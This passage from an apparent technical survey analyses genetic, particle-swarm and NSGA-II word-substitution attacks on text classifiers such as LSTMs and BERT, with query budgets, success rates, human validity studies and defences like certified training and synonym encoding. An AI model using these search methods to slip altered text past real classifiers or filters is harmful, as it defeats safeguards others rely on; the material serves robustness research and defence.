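Alzantot and colleagues set out to change as few words as possible while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. They enforce these aims outside the fitness function. They use embedding distance to filter for meaning and a language model to filter for grammar, and they cap the share of changed words at 20% for reviews and 25% for SNLI.

The attack gives no advantage to texts with fewer changed words, so two members with the same probability are equally likely to become parents, even if one has three changed words and the other has twelve.

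The number of changed words tends to grow with each generation. If the parents have a and b changed words, the child has (a + b)/2 on average before Perturb. This is because a position changed in only one parent has an even chance of staying changed. Perturb then changes another word, unless it picks one that has already changed, so the average member gains almost one changed word per generation. By this estimate, a 100-word review reaches its cap of 20 changed words after about 20 generations, which is also when the search ends. A nine-word SNLI sentence has a cap of two, and the average member reaches it in the first round of crossover. After that, most of the population is over the cap, and the remaining generations contribute little.

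The attack limits the number of changes mainly by stopping as soon as the label flips. It has no step that undoes unnecessary changes, although crossover can undo some by chance.

### How many queries it needs

Alzantot and colleagues report running times but no query counts. However, an upper bound on queries can be calculated from their pseudocode by considering a run that never succeeds and assuming that Perturb always has four replacements to test.

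| Step | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| building the first population | 60 × 4 | 240 |
| measuring fitness | 20 × 60 | 1,200 |
| applying Perturb to the children | 20 × 59 × 4 | 4,720 |
| total | | 6,160 |

Perturb has already scored the text it returns, so a program that stores these scores can skip the 1,200 fitness queries, which lowers the maximum to 4,960 queries. A run that succeeds in the first population needs at most 300.

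The ceiling doesn't depend on the length of the text, so the attack is particularly wasteful on short texts. A nine-word sentence with eight candidates for each word has only 9 × 8 + 36 × 64 = 2,376 versions with one or two changes. An attacker could try them all without reaching half the ceiling, and would find any that work.

Measured query counts are of the same order. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, ran a faster variant from TextAttack on IMDB reviews. It averaged 3,558 queries when it succeeded and 8,069 when it failed. It can exceed the ceiling partly because TextAttack's version of Perturb tries another word whenever no replacement raises the score.

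### Results on reviews and entailment

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews and 500 SNLI pairs, all of which the victim models had classified correctly. They limited the reviews to 100 words. As a baseline, they applied Perturb greedily to a single text, without a population.

| Attack | IMDB success rate | IMDB words changed | SNLI success rate | SNLI words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
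| greedy Perturb | 52% | 19% | not run | not run |
| genetic attack | 97% | 14.7% | 70% | 23% |

Successful attacks averaged 43.5 seconds per review and 5 seconds per SNLI pair on one graphics card. Alzantot and colleagues left the baseline out of the SNLI experiment because it had no success within the cap.

Alzantot et al. conclude that the population makes the difference. It clearly makes some difference, but the genetic attack also had a much larger query budget, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of combining texts from the benefit of more attempts. Greedy Perturb can change at most 20 words of a 100-word review before it hits the cap, which takes about 80 queries if it never draws the same word twice. The genetic attack can use 77 times as many. A fairer baseline would restart greedy Perturb from the original text until it had used the same number of queries. Since Perturb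 chooses positions at random, each restart would make a different series of changes.

The baseline also wasn't strong, because it chose positions at random, whereas the later TextFooler and PWWS attacks rank the words first. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran the genetic search and TextFooler's deletion-ranked search against BERT under TextFooler's constraints. The genetic search had the higher success rate, 95.0% to 91.1%, but used more than 40 times as many queries. This lead was much smaller than its 97% to 52% lead over the random baseline.

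Alzantot and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on SNLI to its short sentences, which average nine words. The average modification rate of 23% is about two words out of nine, so most successful attacks must have changed as many words as the cap allowed.

Alzantot et al. attacked models that were small even by the standards of 2018. The review classifier was an LSTM with 128 units and an accuracy of 90%. The SNLI model, which had an accuracy of 83%, added up the word embeddings of each sentence before comparing the two, so it had no information about word order. In the published sentiment examples, the LSTM's confidence in the original label ranges from 50.5% to 78%. Its prediction for one review flipped when "trite" became "petty", but it had been almost undecided before the change.

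Larger models don't reliably stop the attack. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) reports that BERT kept only 16.4% accuracy on IMDB under a genetic attack. But when Mozes and colleagues used the faster variant against RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, it succeeded only 38.2% of the time. Differences in the constraints probably explain much of this gap, so the 97% shouldn't be read as a general success rate for genetic attacks.

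### What human readers thought

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of the adversarial reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. They give no figure for unaltered reviews, but Zang and colleagues found 90% agreement on unaltered texts in their study, so 92.3% is about as high as one could hope for.

The volunteers also compared 100 adversarial reviews with their originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23, which is much closer to the scale's midpoint of 2.5 than to 1, though Alzantot and colleagues describe the difference as small.

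Morris and colleagues think asking about similarity is too lenient, because two texts that differ in a few words can look similar but mean different things. They used the genetic attack on an LSTM trained on IMDB and asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.70, below the 4 they consider the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and they suspect this is because TextFooler also checks the similarity of whole sentences. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 32% of the genetic attack's texts and 50% of TextFooler's. However, TextFooler was attacking BERT, so the difference may be partly due to the victim model.

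These results are compatible with the 92.3% because a review usually contains many clues to its sentiment, and people can recognise a negative review even when some of its sentences are strange. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, 86% of the faster variant's successful texts kept their sentiment. But one of the variant's failed attempts turned "movies i ve ever seen" into "cinema i ve always observed", and readers rated that text 1.5 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original. The attack preserves the label much better than the meaning, but an adversarial example must by definition preserve both.

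The volunteers saw no texts from SNLI, where changing a single word can change the correct answer. In one printed example, the premise describes protesters walking down a street with signs, and the attack changes "signs of protest" to "signals of protest" in the second sentence. The model's new answer, "contradiction", is wrong, but the original answer, "entailment", is no longer clearly right either. The 70% success rate on SNLI may therefore include many invalid attacks.

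### The failed defence

Alzantot and colleagues also tried to defend the review classifier with adversarial training, which means adding adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. They generated 1,000 examples from the IMDB training set, added them to its 25,000 reviews and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified almost all of the 1,000 correctly but was no more robust on the test set.

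They take this as evidence that the attack produces diverse examples. A simpler explanation is that 1,000 examples, less than 4% of the training data, were too few. Morris and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They added 7,382 TextFooler examples to the 9,595 training texts of MR and, averaging over five runs, also found no significant change in robustness. The evidence is mixed, though, because Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement from TextFooler examples.

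Both experiments generated their examples once, from a model that had already finished training. The standard method for images generates new examples throughout training, so that they target the model's current weaknesses. The genetic attack is too slow for this. At 43.5 seconds per review, one pass through the 25,000 training reviews would take more than twelve days.

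## Cheaper and wider searches, and the first defences, 2019 to 2022

The 2018 attack can use thousands of queries on one text, and its substitutes can drift from the original word. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers changed nearly every part of the attack, including the candidate sets, the choice of positions, the crossover and, in one case, the genetic algorithm itself. Two of the papers also proposed ways to defend a classifier.

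### Fixed or drifting candidates

In the 2018 attack, changing one word alters the language model's scores for the words around it. This can allow or rule out other substitutions, so the attack has to recompute the scores as it runs. Jia and colleagues avoided this by computing all candidate substitutions from the original text and letting each word change only once. They also used a faster language model that can read longer contexts. They rejected any candidate that lowered the text's log-likelihood by more than a set threshold, which could leave a word with no candidates.

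A chain of small steps can no longer lead from "good" to "bad", and the set of allowed texts is fixed before the search starts. That set is still enormous because Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word, which gives the median IMDB review 10^31 allowed versions. TextAttack includes this design as a faster version of the 2018 attack, and Mozes and colleagues ran this variant.

In the same month, Wang, Jin and He (2019) took the opposite approach in *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level*. They argued that changing each position only once traps the search in local optima. Their Improved Genetic Algorithm (IGA) looks up synonyms of the current word, so it can reach words that aren't on the original word's list. It can also restore the original word. Capping the number of changes per position limits the drift but doesn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues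 describe the 2018 attack as changing each position only once, while Jia and colleagues describe it as changing the same word repeatedly. How much of IGA is new depends on which description is right.

IGA also builds its first population differently, creating one member for each changeable word in the text and replacing that word with the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label. A text with 100 changeable words therefore starts with 100 members, one for each word, whereas the 60 random draws of the 2018 attack must miss at least 40 of those words. This requires IGA to test every synonym of every word at the start, as PWWS does.

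IGA's crossover cuts both parents at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Suppose a 20-word text has a useful change at word 10 in one parent and another at word 11 in the other. The child gets both only if the cut falls between these words and the parent with the change at word 10 supplies the first part, which happens 1 time in 40. Uniform crossover combines them a quarter of the time. But if one parent already has both changes and the other has neither, the single cut keeps the pair nearly half the time, while uniform crossover still does so a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues chose the single cut because it is closer to biological crossover, and they report only the combined effect of all their changes to the algorithm.

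That effect was small on IMDB, where the 2018 attack had left little room for improvement. IGA lowered the accuracy of all three victim models to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 7.1% for the 2018 attack. With 200 reviews per model, the largest gap is about 14 reviews and the other two are four or fewer. IGA changed fewer words than the 2018 attack against an LSTM on IMDB (5.3% compared with 10.0%) but more against a convolutional network on AG News (12.1% compared with 10.3%).

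Changing fewer words didn't always preserve the meaning better. In the published examples, both attacks change the "worst" film a reviewer has ever seen to the "hardest", and IGA changes a "warm" experience to a "lukewarm" one.

### Sememes and particle swarms

Zang and colleagues replaced both the candidate words and the search method. Their candidates come from HowNet, which describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 units of meaning, called sememes. One word can replace another if both have the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other.

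Such a small set of units can't distinguish all meanings. For "pie", HowNet supplied more than 60 candidates, including "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn". Swapping one food for another changes the content of a film review, though rarely its sentiment.

The swarm's candidate texts, called particles, persist for the whole run, and each moves towards both its own best version so far and the best version that any particle has reached. In the usual form, a velocity determines how far a particle moves along each coordinate. A word can't move part of the way to another word, so Zang and colleagues use the velocity at each position to set the probability of a change there. The update for position d is

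v_d ← ω v_d + (1 − ω) [I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]

Here x_d is the particle's current word, p_d is the word in its own best version, and g_d is the word in the swarm's best version. The function I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the run, which gradually reduces the effect of the old velocity. If the particle moves towards one of the best versions, it copies each word from that version with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−v_d)).

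If ω is 0.5, the old velocity is 0.2 and the current word differs from the word in both best versions, the new velocity is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, which gives a 29% chance of copying. If the current word matched both, the velocity would be 1.1 and the chance 75%, but copying would change nothing. The printed formula therefore makes copying least likely when it would change the word. A swarm is supposed to move towards its best versions, so the sign of I is probably a misprint. With the sign reversed, the chance in the first case would be 75%.

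After moving, a particle may receive a random substitution. The probability is 1 minus twice the share of words already changed, with a minimum of zero, so it is 80% when 10% of the words have been changed and zero once half have. The 2018 attack does not limit the number of changes this way during its search.

Zang and colleagues tested each source of candidates with each search method, which helps to separate the effect of the candidates from that of the search. These are success rates against BERT.

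| Candidates | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| WordNet | genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet | swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet | greedy | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| HowNet | swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The published results for HowNet with the genetic search are identical, in all six combinations of dataset and model, to those for embedding candidates with the swarm. At least one set is presumably a copying error, so the table leaves out both.

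With WordNet candidates, replacing the genetic search with the swarm adds 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points. Keeping the swarm and replacing WordNet with HowNet adds only 2.5 points on the long IMDB reviews, but 10.3 on SST-2 and 16.3 on SNLI. A short text has few positions to change, so more options at each position help a lot, and a better search can't make up for missing candidates. The comparison between the two searches isn't entirely fair, because Zang and colleagues matched population size and number of rounds but not number of queries.

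A larger candidate set can raise the success rate simply by allowing worse substitutes, which is why TextAttack's documentation warns against comparing complete attacks. But human ratings suggest that most of the gain here is real. On SST-2, human readers gave the original label to 72.0% of the HowNet swarm's successful examples against BERT, which isn't significantly different from the 2018 attack's rate. About 66% of the swarm's attacks therefore fooled BERT and kept their label, against 49% for the 2018 attack.

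### Word ranking returns

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Heuristic-word-selection Genetic Algorithm for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, dropped the random choice of word positions. Singh and colleagues describe what appears to be this attack. It deletes each word in turn to find the influential ones, then takes up to ten counter-fitted neighbours of each as candidate replacements. The first population already has the most influential words replaced. The fitness function includes cosine similarity to the original text, so unlike the 2018 function, it can favour members that stay closer in meaning.

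However, the attack always changes all of the influential words. This fixes the number of changes before the search starts, and the search only varies the synonyms used at those positions. If two of five changes would have been enough, the attack still makes all five. Deletion scoring also misses words that matter only when replaced, so the attack never changes them.

*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* aims to reduce queries by learning from earlier ones. Its genetic version sets each word's chance of being changed in the first generation using word importances from the logistic regression described earlier, instead of the 2018 attack's neighbour counts. The regression uses queries from attacks on previous texts, so the attack has more data to draw on as it works through a dataset.

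A second way to reduce queries is to reuse the direction of a successful swap in embedding space. If replacing "wonderful" with "wondrous" has lowered the victim's confidence more than any other swap so far, the attack stores the vector from the first word to the second. For the next word, it finds about 30 neighbours but queries the victim with only the five or so that lie in the most similar direction from that word. The population has about five members instead of 60, and the search can run for about 140 generations.

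These are the results against BERT on IMDB. The greedy attack is TextFooler.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| genetic with both savings | 13.6% | 7.6% | 212 |
| greedy | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| greedy with both savings | 13.4% | 6.1% | 404 |

The new average of 212 queries is below the 240 that the 2018 attack can use just to build its first population. At Google Cloud's prices at the time, 1,000 queries of 500 characters cost between $0.50 and $1, so the cost of attacking one text fell from several dollars to between 10 and 20 cents.

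But the thirtyfold reduction is measured against the figures in the first row, which come from another paper and were not rerun under the same conditions. The much smaller population may also account for a large part of the difference. The greedy comparison is more reliable because it uses a fresh run of TextFooler's released code. In that comparison, the two techniques cut queries by a factor of 2.8 with no change in the share of words replaced.

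The modification rate of the genetic attack rose from 4.9% to 7.6%, perhaps partly because it now succeeded on harder texts. The learned ranking is another likely cause. Adding only the ranking to the greedy attack raised its modification rate from 6.1% to 8.7%, while adding only the direction rule lowered it to 4.2%. The improved genetic attack uses about half as many queries as the improved greedy attack but changes more words, so neither dominates the other.

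### Certifying every substitution at once

Adversarial training, which had failed for Alzantot and colleagues, did little better in these later studies. Zang and colleagues enlarged the SST-2 training set by 10% with 692 of their own adversarial examples and retrained the victim model. Their attack's success rate fell by 2.9 percentage points from 93.8%. When they used 692 examples they had checked by hand for validity, it fell by 4.3 points.

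When the candidate sets are fixed, a defender can instead try to prove that no allowed combination of word substitutions changes the label. Jia and colleagues did this with interval bound propagation, a method from image classification that computes a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network.

Suppose a classifier represents a word by two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score 2x₁ − x₂. A score above zero means "positive". The word "good" has two allowed replacements.

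| Word | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| fine | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| decent | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The method draws the smallest box that contains all three words, with x₁ between 0.6 and 1.0 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.9. To find the lowest possible score, it uses the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3. The highest possible score is 2 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. Since the lowest score is above zero, no allowed replacement can flip the label. In a deeper network, the resulting limits become the input to the next layer. A ReLU unit's output never decreases as its input grows, so the method applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

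Each word needs only one box, so the work doesn't grow with the number of combinations, but the limits can be too wide. The lowest score in the box is 0.3, at the corner (0.6, 0.9), where there is no word. The lowest score of a real word is 0.7. If the rest of the text lowered every score by 0.5, all three words would still give the right label, but the lower limit would be −0.2 and the certificate would fail.

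Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to have tight limits. They minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the loss over all substitutions, and widened the boxes gradually during training. They also added a trainable layer that rearranges the word vectors so that the boxes fit the candidates more tightly. Without it, they couldn't get certified accuracy above 52.2%.

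The table shows their results for convolutional networks on IMDB. Data augmentation here means adding four randomly altered copies of each training review.

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

On SNLI, the best model trained with interval bounds had 75.0% accuracy under attack and 72.7% certified accuracy. Data augmentation did better on SNLI than on IMDB, reaching up to 70.8% accuracy under attack, probably because short sentences have fewer combinations to cover.

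The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns. For the model trained with interval bounds, the genetic attack flipped about 60 of the 1,000 test reviews, and a perfect search could have flipped at most eight more. The attack therefore missed at most about one in eight of the reviews that could be flipped. This is rare direct evidence of how thorough a genetic search is, but the model was an easy test. Jia and colleagues found that the attack either fooled this model by changing a couple of words or failed, so it seldom had to find a large combination of changes. For the other two models, the gap between the columns is too wide to tell how many successful attacks the search missed.

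Certified training also lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. But checking a model on 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds with certification, compared with over three hours with attacks.

The method didn't work for larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. *SAFER* (2020) avoids the problem by treating the model as a black box. It averages the model's predictions over random synonym replacements and computes how far any allowed substitution could shift this average. For example, if the correct label has a share of 0.80, the other 0.20, and the largest possible shift is 0.25, the correct label keeps at least 0.55 and the other reaches at most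 0.45, so the prediction is certified.

This averaging also makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered texts. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the random replacements connect many unrelated words, and that SAFER's accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as it gained some robustness. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, about seven points more than the next best method on each.

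### One code for all synonyms

Wang and colleagues proposed a simpler defence, the synonym encoding method. It puts an encoder in front of the classifier to give each group of synonyms a single code, and retrains the classifier on the encoded texts. Because the classifier then receives the same input for every synonym in a group, swapping them can't affect it.

It is hard to decide where a group ends. Jia and colleagues had rejected merging all linked neighbours because "good" and "terrible" would share a code. Wang and colleagues build the groups one word at a time. Their method gives each word without a code the code of its closest synonym that has one. If no synonym has a code, the word becomes a new code. The method then assigns the word's code to any of its synonyms that still lack one.

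The result depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the words. Suppose "fine" is close to "decent", "decent" to "passable" and "passable" to "mediocre", with no other links. If the algorithm processes them in that order, all four get the same code, and the classifier can no longer distinguish "fine" from "mediocre". If it processes "fine" first and "mediocre" second, it forms two groups of two, and an attacker can still change the classifier's input by replacing "decent" with "passable".

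In practice, the defence lost little accuracy and stopped most attacks. These are the accuracies of a convolutional network on IMDB.

| Defence | No attack | PWWS | 2018 genetic attack | IGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.7% | 4.4% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| adversarial training | 89.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| synonym encoding | 86.8% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 65.1% |

Synonym encoding lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews less than interval bounds do, but it comes with no guarantee. The defended model seems to keep almost 72% accuracy when tested only with the 2018 attack, but IGA finds more of the remaining weaknesses, as the last column shows, and a stronger search might find others.

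Both defences also depend on the defender knowing which substitutes the attacker will use. The attack that Singh and colleagues published in 2026 searches for words that fit the gap left by the original word, whether or not they resemble it. A certificate or shared code based on near-synonyms might not cover such a swap. But many of these swaps change the meaning, so they don't produce valid adversarial examples.

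## Several objectives at once: the NSGA-II attack of Mathai et al., 2020

The genetic attacks described so far compare candidate texts by a single number. Mathai and colleagues, at IBM Research, instead gave each text three scores and used NSGA-II to compare them by dominance.

### What a weighted sum cannot find

Suppose each rewrite of a text gets two scores from 0 to 10, one for how well it fools the victim model and one for how close it stays to the original. Three rewrites score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), so none dominates another. A weighted sum with weights w and 1 − w gives them totals of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so (4, 4) never has the highest total. Yet it may be the only useful rewrite, because the first no longer resembles the original and the second is too close to the original to fool the victim model.

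*ParetoChat* (2026) calls a point like (4, 4) unsupported because it is on the Pareto front but no weighted sum selects it. Supported points lie on the outer boundary of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around all the points. Here the boundary runs straight from (10, 0) to (0, 10) through (5, 5), so (4, 4) lies inside it. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, add that if the whole front curves inwards like this, weighted sums reach only its two ends. They consider weighted sums problematic when the shape of the front is not known in advance, which is usually the case for an attacker.

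This argument applies to sums but not to every way of combining the two scores into a single number. Multiplying them gives 0, 0 and 16, so maximizing the product selects (4, 4). But the attacker still has to choose the formula before the search.

### How NSGA-II chooses the survivors

Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced NSGA-II as a general method for problems with several objectives. With a population of N, each generation has four steps:

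1. The algorithm repeatedly draws two members at random and makes the better one a parent. Crossover and mutation then produce N children.
2. It puts parents and children into one pool of 2N, so a good parent can survive if its children are worse.
3. It sorts the pool into fronts. The first front contains every solution that no other solution dominates. The algorithm sets these aside, and the solutions that nothing in the remaining pool dominates form the second front, and so on.
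4. It fills the next population one front at a time. If a front is too large for the remaining places, the members with the largest crowding distance get them.

Step 1 uses the same two criteria to compare two members. The one in the earlier front wins, and crowding distance breaks ties.

Crowding distance measures how much empty space surrounds a solution within its front. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front by that objective's values. The solutions at the two ends get an infinite distance, so they are the last to go. Every other solution gets

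Σ (value of next neighbour − value of previous neighbour) / (largest value − smallest value)

where the sum runs over the objectives. Dividing by the range stops an objective with large numbers from outweighing the rest.

In an invented example, N is 3 and the pool has six texts. The two objectives to maximise are the change in the victim's output and the overlap with the original text. Text C scores 0.3 and 0.8, so it dominates text F, which scores 0.2 and 0.7. The five texts other than F form the first front.

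| Text | Change in output | Overlap | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unaltered) | 0.0 | 1.0 | infinite |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.350 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.225 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.5 | infinite |

C's neighbours are B and D, so its distance is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 + (0.9 − 0.6)/0.5 = 0.75 + 0.60 = 1.35. Only three of the front's five members can survive, and these are A, C and E.

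Suppose there are two labels, the victim model gave the correct one a probability of 0.90 before the attack, and every change in that probability is a drop. A drop of more than 0.40 flips the label, so only D and E are successful attacks. NSGA-II has kept the unaltered text and discarded D, the successful attack with the most overlap. Deb and colleagues designed the algorithm to spread the population along the front, but most of that front is of no use to an attacker.

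NSGA-II loses fewer points of the front when its population is larger. Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*, studied a simple two-objective problem in which every solution is on the front. They proved that NSGA-II never loses a point of the front once its population is at least four times the size of the front. In their experiments, a population the same size as the front missed about 20% of it.

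With three or more objectives, crowding distance becomes unreliable. On a two-objective front, sorting by one objective is the same as sorting by the other in reverse, so a solution has the same neighbours in both lists. Zheng and Doerr (2022) point out in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* that this no longer holds with three objectives, and they give an example with four objectives and five solutions. Two solutions score 99 and 101, in either order, on the first two objectives, and 0 and 200 on the last two. Another two score 0 and 200 on the first two, and 99 and 101, in either order, on the last two. The fifth solution scores 100 on all four.

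NSGA-II removes the fifth solution first, although it is far from all the others and a sensible measure would keep it. On each objective separately, its value falls between a 99 and a 101, so its crowding distance is only 0.08, while each of the others has at least 3.9. Zheng and Doerr proved that NSGA-II needs at least exponential time to find the whole front on versions of their simple problem with three or more objectives. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) attributes this to treating the objectives separately and proposes a different distance.

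The attack by Mathai and colleagues has three objectives. It needs only one good text, so gaps in the Pareto front matter less than they would to someone who wants the full range of trade-offs. Also, two of the objectives reward closeness to the original text, which probably makes the problem behave more like one with two objectives.

### From the original text to a population

The attack is score-based. It first removes capitals and punctuation, then uses InferSent, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, to find the important words. InferSent sets each coordinate of the vector to the largest value across all the words, and the attack presumably treats the words that supply these values as important.

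This step ignores the victim model, so it needs no queries but may pick words that hardly affect the model's prediction. It also directs changes towards words that carry much of the sentence's meaning, which the attack is supposed to preserve. Mathai and colleagues suggest that future work could choose the words with LIME, a method for estimating how much each word contributes to a prediction.

For each important word, the attack collects substitutes whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.6 in both the GloVe and the counter-fitted vectors. It then forms all combinations of original and replaced words and draws 64 of them at random as the first population. With ten important words and one substitute for each, there are 1,024 combinations, and a random one changes five words on average. In the 2018 attack, every member of the first population has only one changed word.

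Mutation can change a text in three ways:

- **Neighbours:** the attack replaces a word with a nearby one from the counter-fitted vectors.
- **A sequence-to-sequence model:** a network reads the sentence and writes it out again. Mathai and colleagues trained it to reproduce its input exactly. Its most probable output is usually the same sentence, and its next four differ by one or two words. The attack picks one of the five at random.
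- **Typing errors:** in fewer than 10% of the words, the attack swaps two adjacent letters or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

The attack has a mode that uses only word substitution and a combined mode in which half of the population also gets typing errors.

Mathai and colleagues trained the sequence-to-sequence model partly on the test sets, which contain the texts they later attacked. The training used no labels, so it revealed nothing about the victim model. But because the training included copying these texts, the sequence-to-sequence model might rewrite unfamiliar texts less fluently.

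Each member of the population has a normal and a mutated form. Crossover picks a random point in the text and swaps everything after it between the two parents, once for the normal forms and once for the mutated ones, which gives four children per pair.

### Three objectives and a final score

The attack maximises three objectives:

- f₁ = |victim's output for the altered text − victim's output for the original|
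- f₂ = the positional Jaccard overlap between the two texts
- f₃ = the cosine similarity between their InferSent vectors

The positional Jaccard overlap counts the positions at which both texts have the same word and divides that count by the size of the union. If the attack replaces k words in a text of n words, the overlap is (n − k)/(n + k). Two changes in a 20-word text give 18/22, or 0.82. Changing one letter of a word lowers the overlap as much as replacing the whole word.

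The search runs for up to 60 generations, or until the population stops changing. Unlike the 2018 attack, it doesn't stop at the first flipped label, so it can keep looking for a text closer to the original. On an older graphics card, a generation took 0.5 seconds with the neighbour mutation and 3 seconds with the sequence-to-sequence model, so a full run takes up to 30 seconds per text with the first and 3 minutes with the second. Mathai and colleagues give no query counts. If each generation adds 64 new texts, a full run needs about 3,900 queries.

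The attacker needs one text, not a population, so the attack ends by calculating a score for each remaining candidate:

score = f₂ × f₃ / LM^1.2

LM is a measure of perplexity per word from OpenAI's GPT language model, so a lower value means more fluent text. The attack selects the candidate with the highest score. Mathai and colleagues report average LM values of 5.94 and 5.5 on their two datasets, which are far too low for ordinary perplexities. They are probably average negative log-probabilities, in which case 5.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 380. This affects how much weight fluency has in the score. Doubling the perplexity from 200 to 400 lowers the score by only about 14% if LM is the logarithm, but by 56% if LM is the perplexity itself.

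### Results against one baseline

Mathai and colleagues attacked three LSTM classifiers on SST-2 and on 1,000 IMDB reviews. One reads characters, one reads words, and one uses ELMo embeddings, which draw on both. Their only baseline was DeepWordBug, a 2018 attack that misspells words. The table gives success rates, with the sequence-to-sequence model as the mutator in both modes.

| Dataset | Victim model | Swaps only | Swaps and typing errors | DeepWordBug |
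|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | characters | 63.68% | 73.67% | 42.29% |
| SST-2 | words | 47.40% | 63.52% | 52.21% |
| SST-2 | ELMo | 39.80% | 59.82% | 37.31% |
| IMDB | characters | 34.82% | 39.50% | 14.70% |
| IMDB | words | 23.58% | 42.70% | 24.90% |
| IMDB | ELMo | 22.71% | 27.15% | 14.70% |

The attack's headline averages, 65.67% on SST-2 and 36.45% on IMDB, are for the mode with typing errors, compared with 43.93% and 18.1% for DeepWordBug. With word swaps alone, the averages fall to about 50% and 27%, and the attack does slightly worse than DeepWordBug against the word-based classifier on both datasets. Replacing the sequence-to-sequence model with the simpler neighbour mutation lowers the swaps-only average on SST-2 to about 39%, below DeepWordBug's.

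The sequence-to-sequence model raised the success rate of the swaps-only mode by 4 to 12 percentage points against each of the six victims. In the combined mode, it added at most 3 points.

The combined mode also stayed much closer to the original texts than DeepWordBug did. On SST-2 it changed about two words per text, compared with about six for DeepWordBug, and its average overlap was 0.747 compared with 0.396. On IMDB it changed 11 to 15 words, compared with almost 20. Its texts also had better LM values on both datasets. Because it succeeded more often with fewer changes, it is the better method for attacking a given classifier. But when texts made to fool one classifier were tried on another, DeepWordBug's succeeded more often in nine of twelve pairings. Mathai and colleagues attribute this to DeepWordBug's misspellings, which become an "unknown" marker in any of the classifiers.

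Beating DeepWordBug is little evidence of how the NSGA-II attack compares with other word-substitution attacks. Mathai and colleagues cite the 2018 genetic attack, which had a reported success rate of 97% on IMDB, but did not run it. Long reviews usually give an attacker more useful words to change, and Zang and colleagues found higher success rates on IMDB than on SST-2. But the NSGA-II attack had lower success rates on IMDB than on SST-2 against every victim model, which suggests that its search works poorly when there are more combinations to try.

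The published "degraded accuracy" figures are 100% minus the success rate, so they leave out the texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. For the character-based classifier on SST-2, the original accuracy is 75.26% and the degraded accuracy is 26.33%. If the success rate covers only texts classified correctly at first, the accuracy under attack as usually defined would be 75.26% × 0.2633, or about 20%.

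### What the 94% measures

Mathai and colleagues showed 34 computer science students and researchers pairs of original and altered texts and asked them to label each text. They collected 831 data points, and 94% of the answers gave both texts the same label. The abstract states that users were unable to distinguish the original from the altered text 94% of the time, but the study didn't test this. A reader can easily notice which text was altered and still label both negative.

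The 94% is therefore closer to a measure of validity, and a good result for one. It is a little inflated, because seeing the two texts as a pair probably encourages people to give them the same label. A pair also counts as a success if the reader gives both texts the same wrong label.

The users also considered the original and altered texts similar in meaning in 85% of cases. They rated the naturalness and grammar of the altered texts at 3.2 out of 5, slightly below the 3.5 they gave the originals. The published examples vary in how well they preserve meaning. Replacing "outlandish" with "outrageous" hardly changes one SST-2 review, but in an IMDB review the attack replaced "comprehend" with "scavenge".

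### Weaknesses in the objectives

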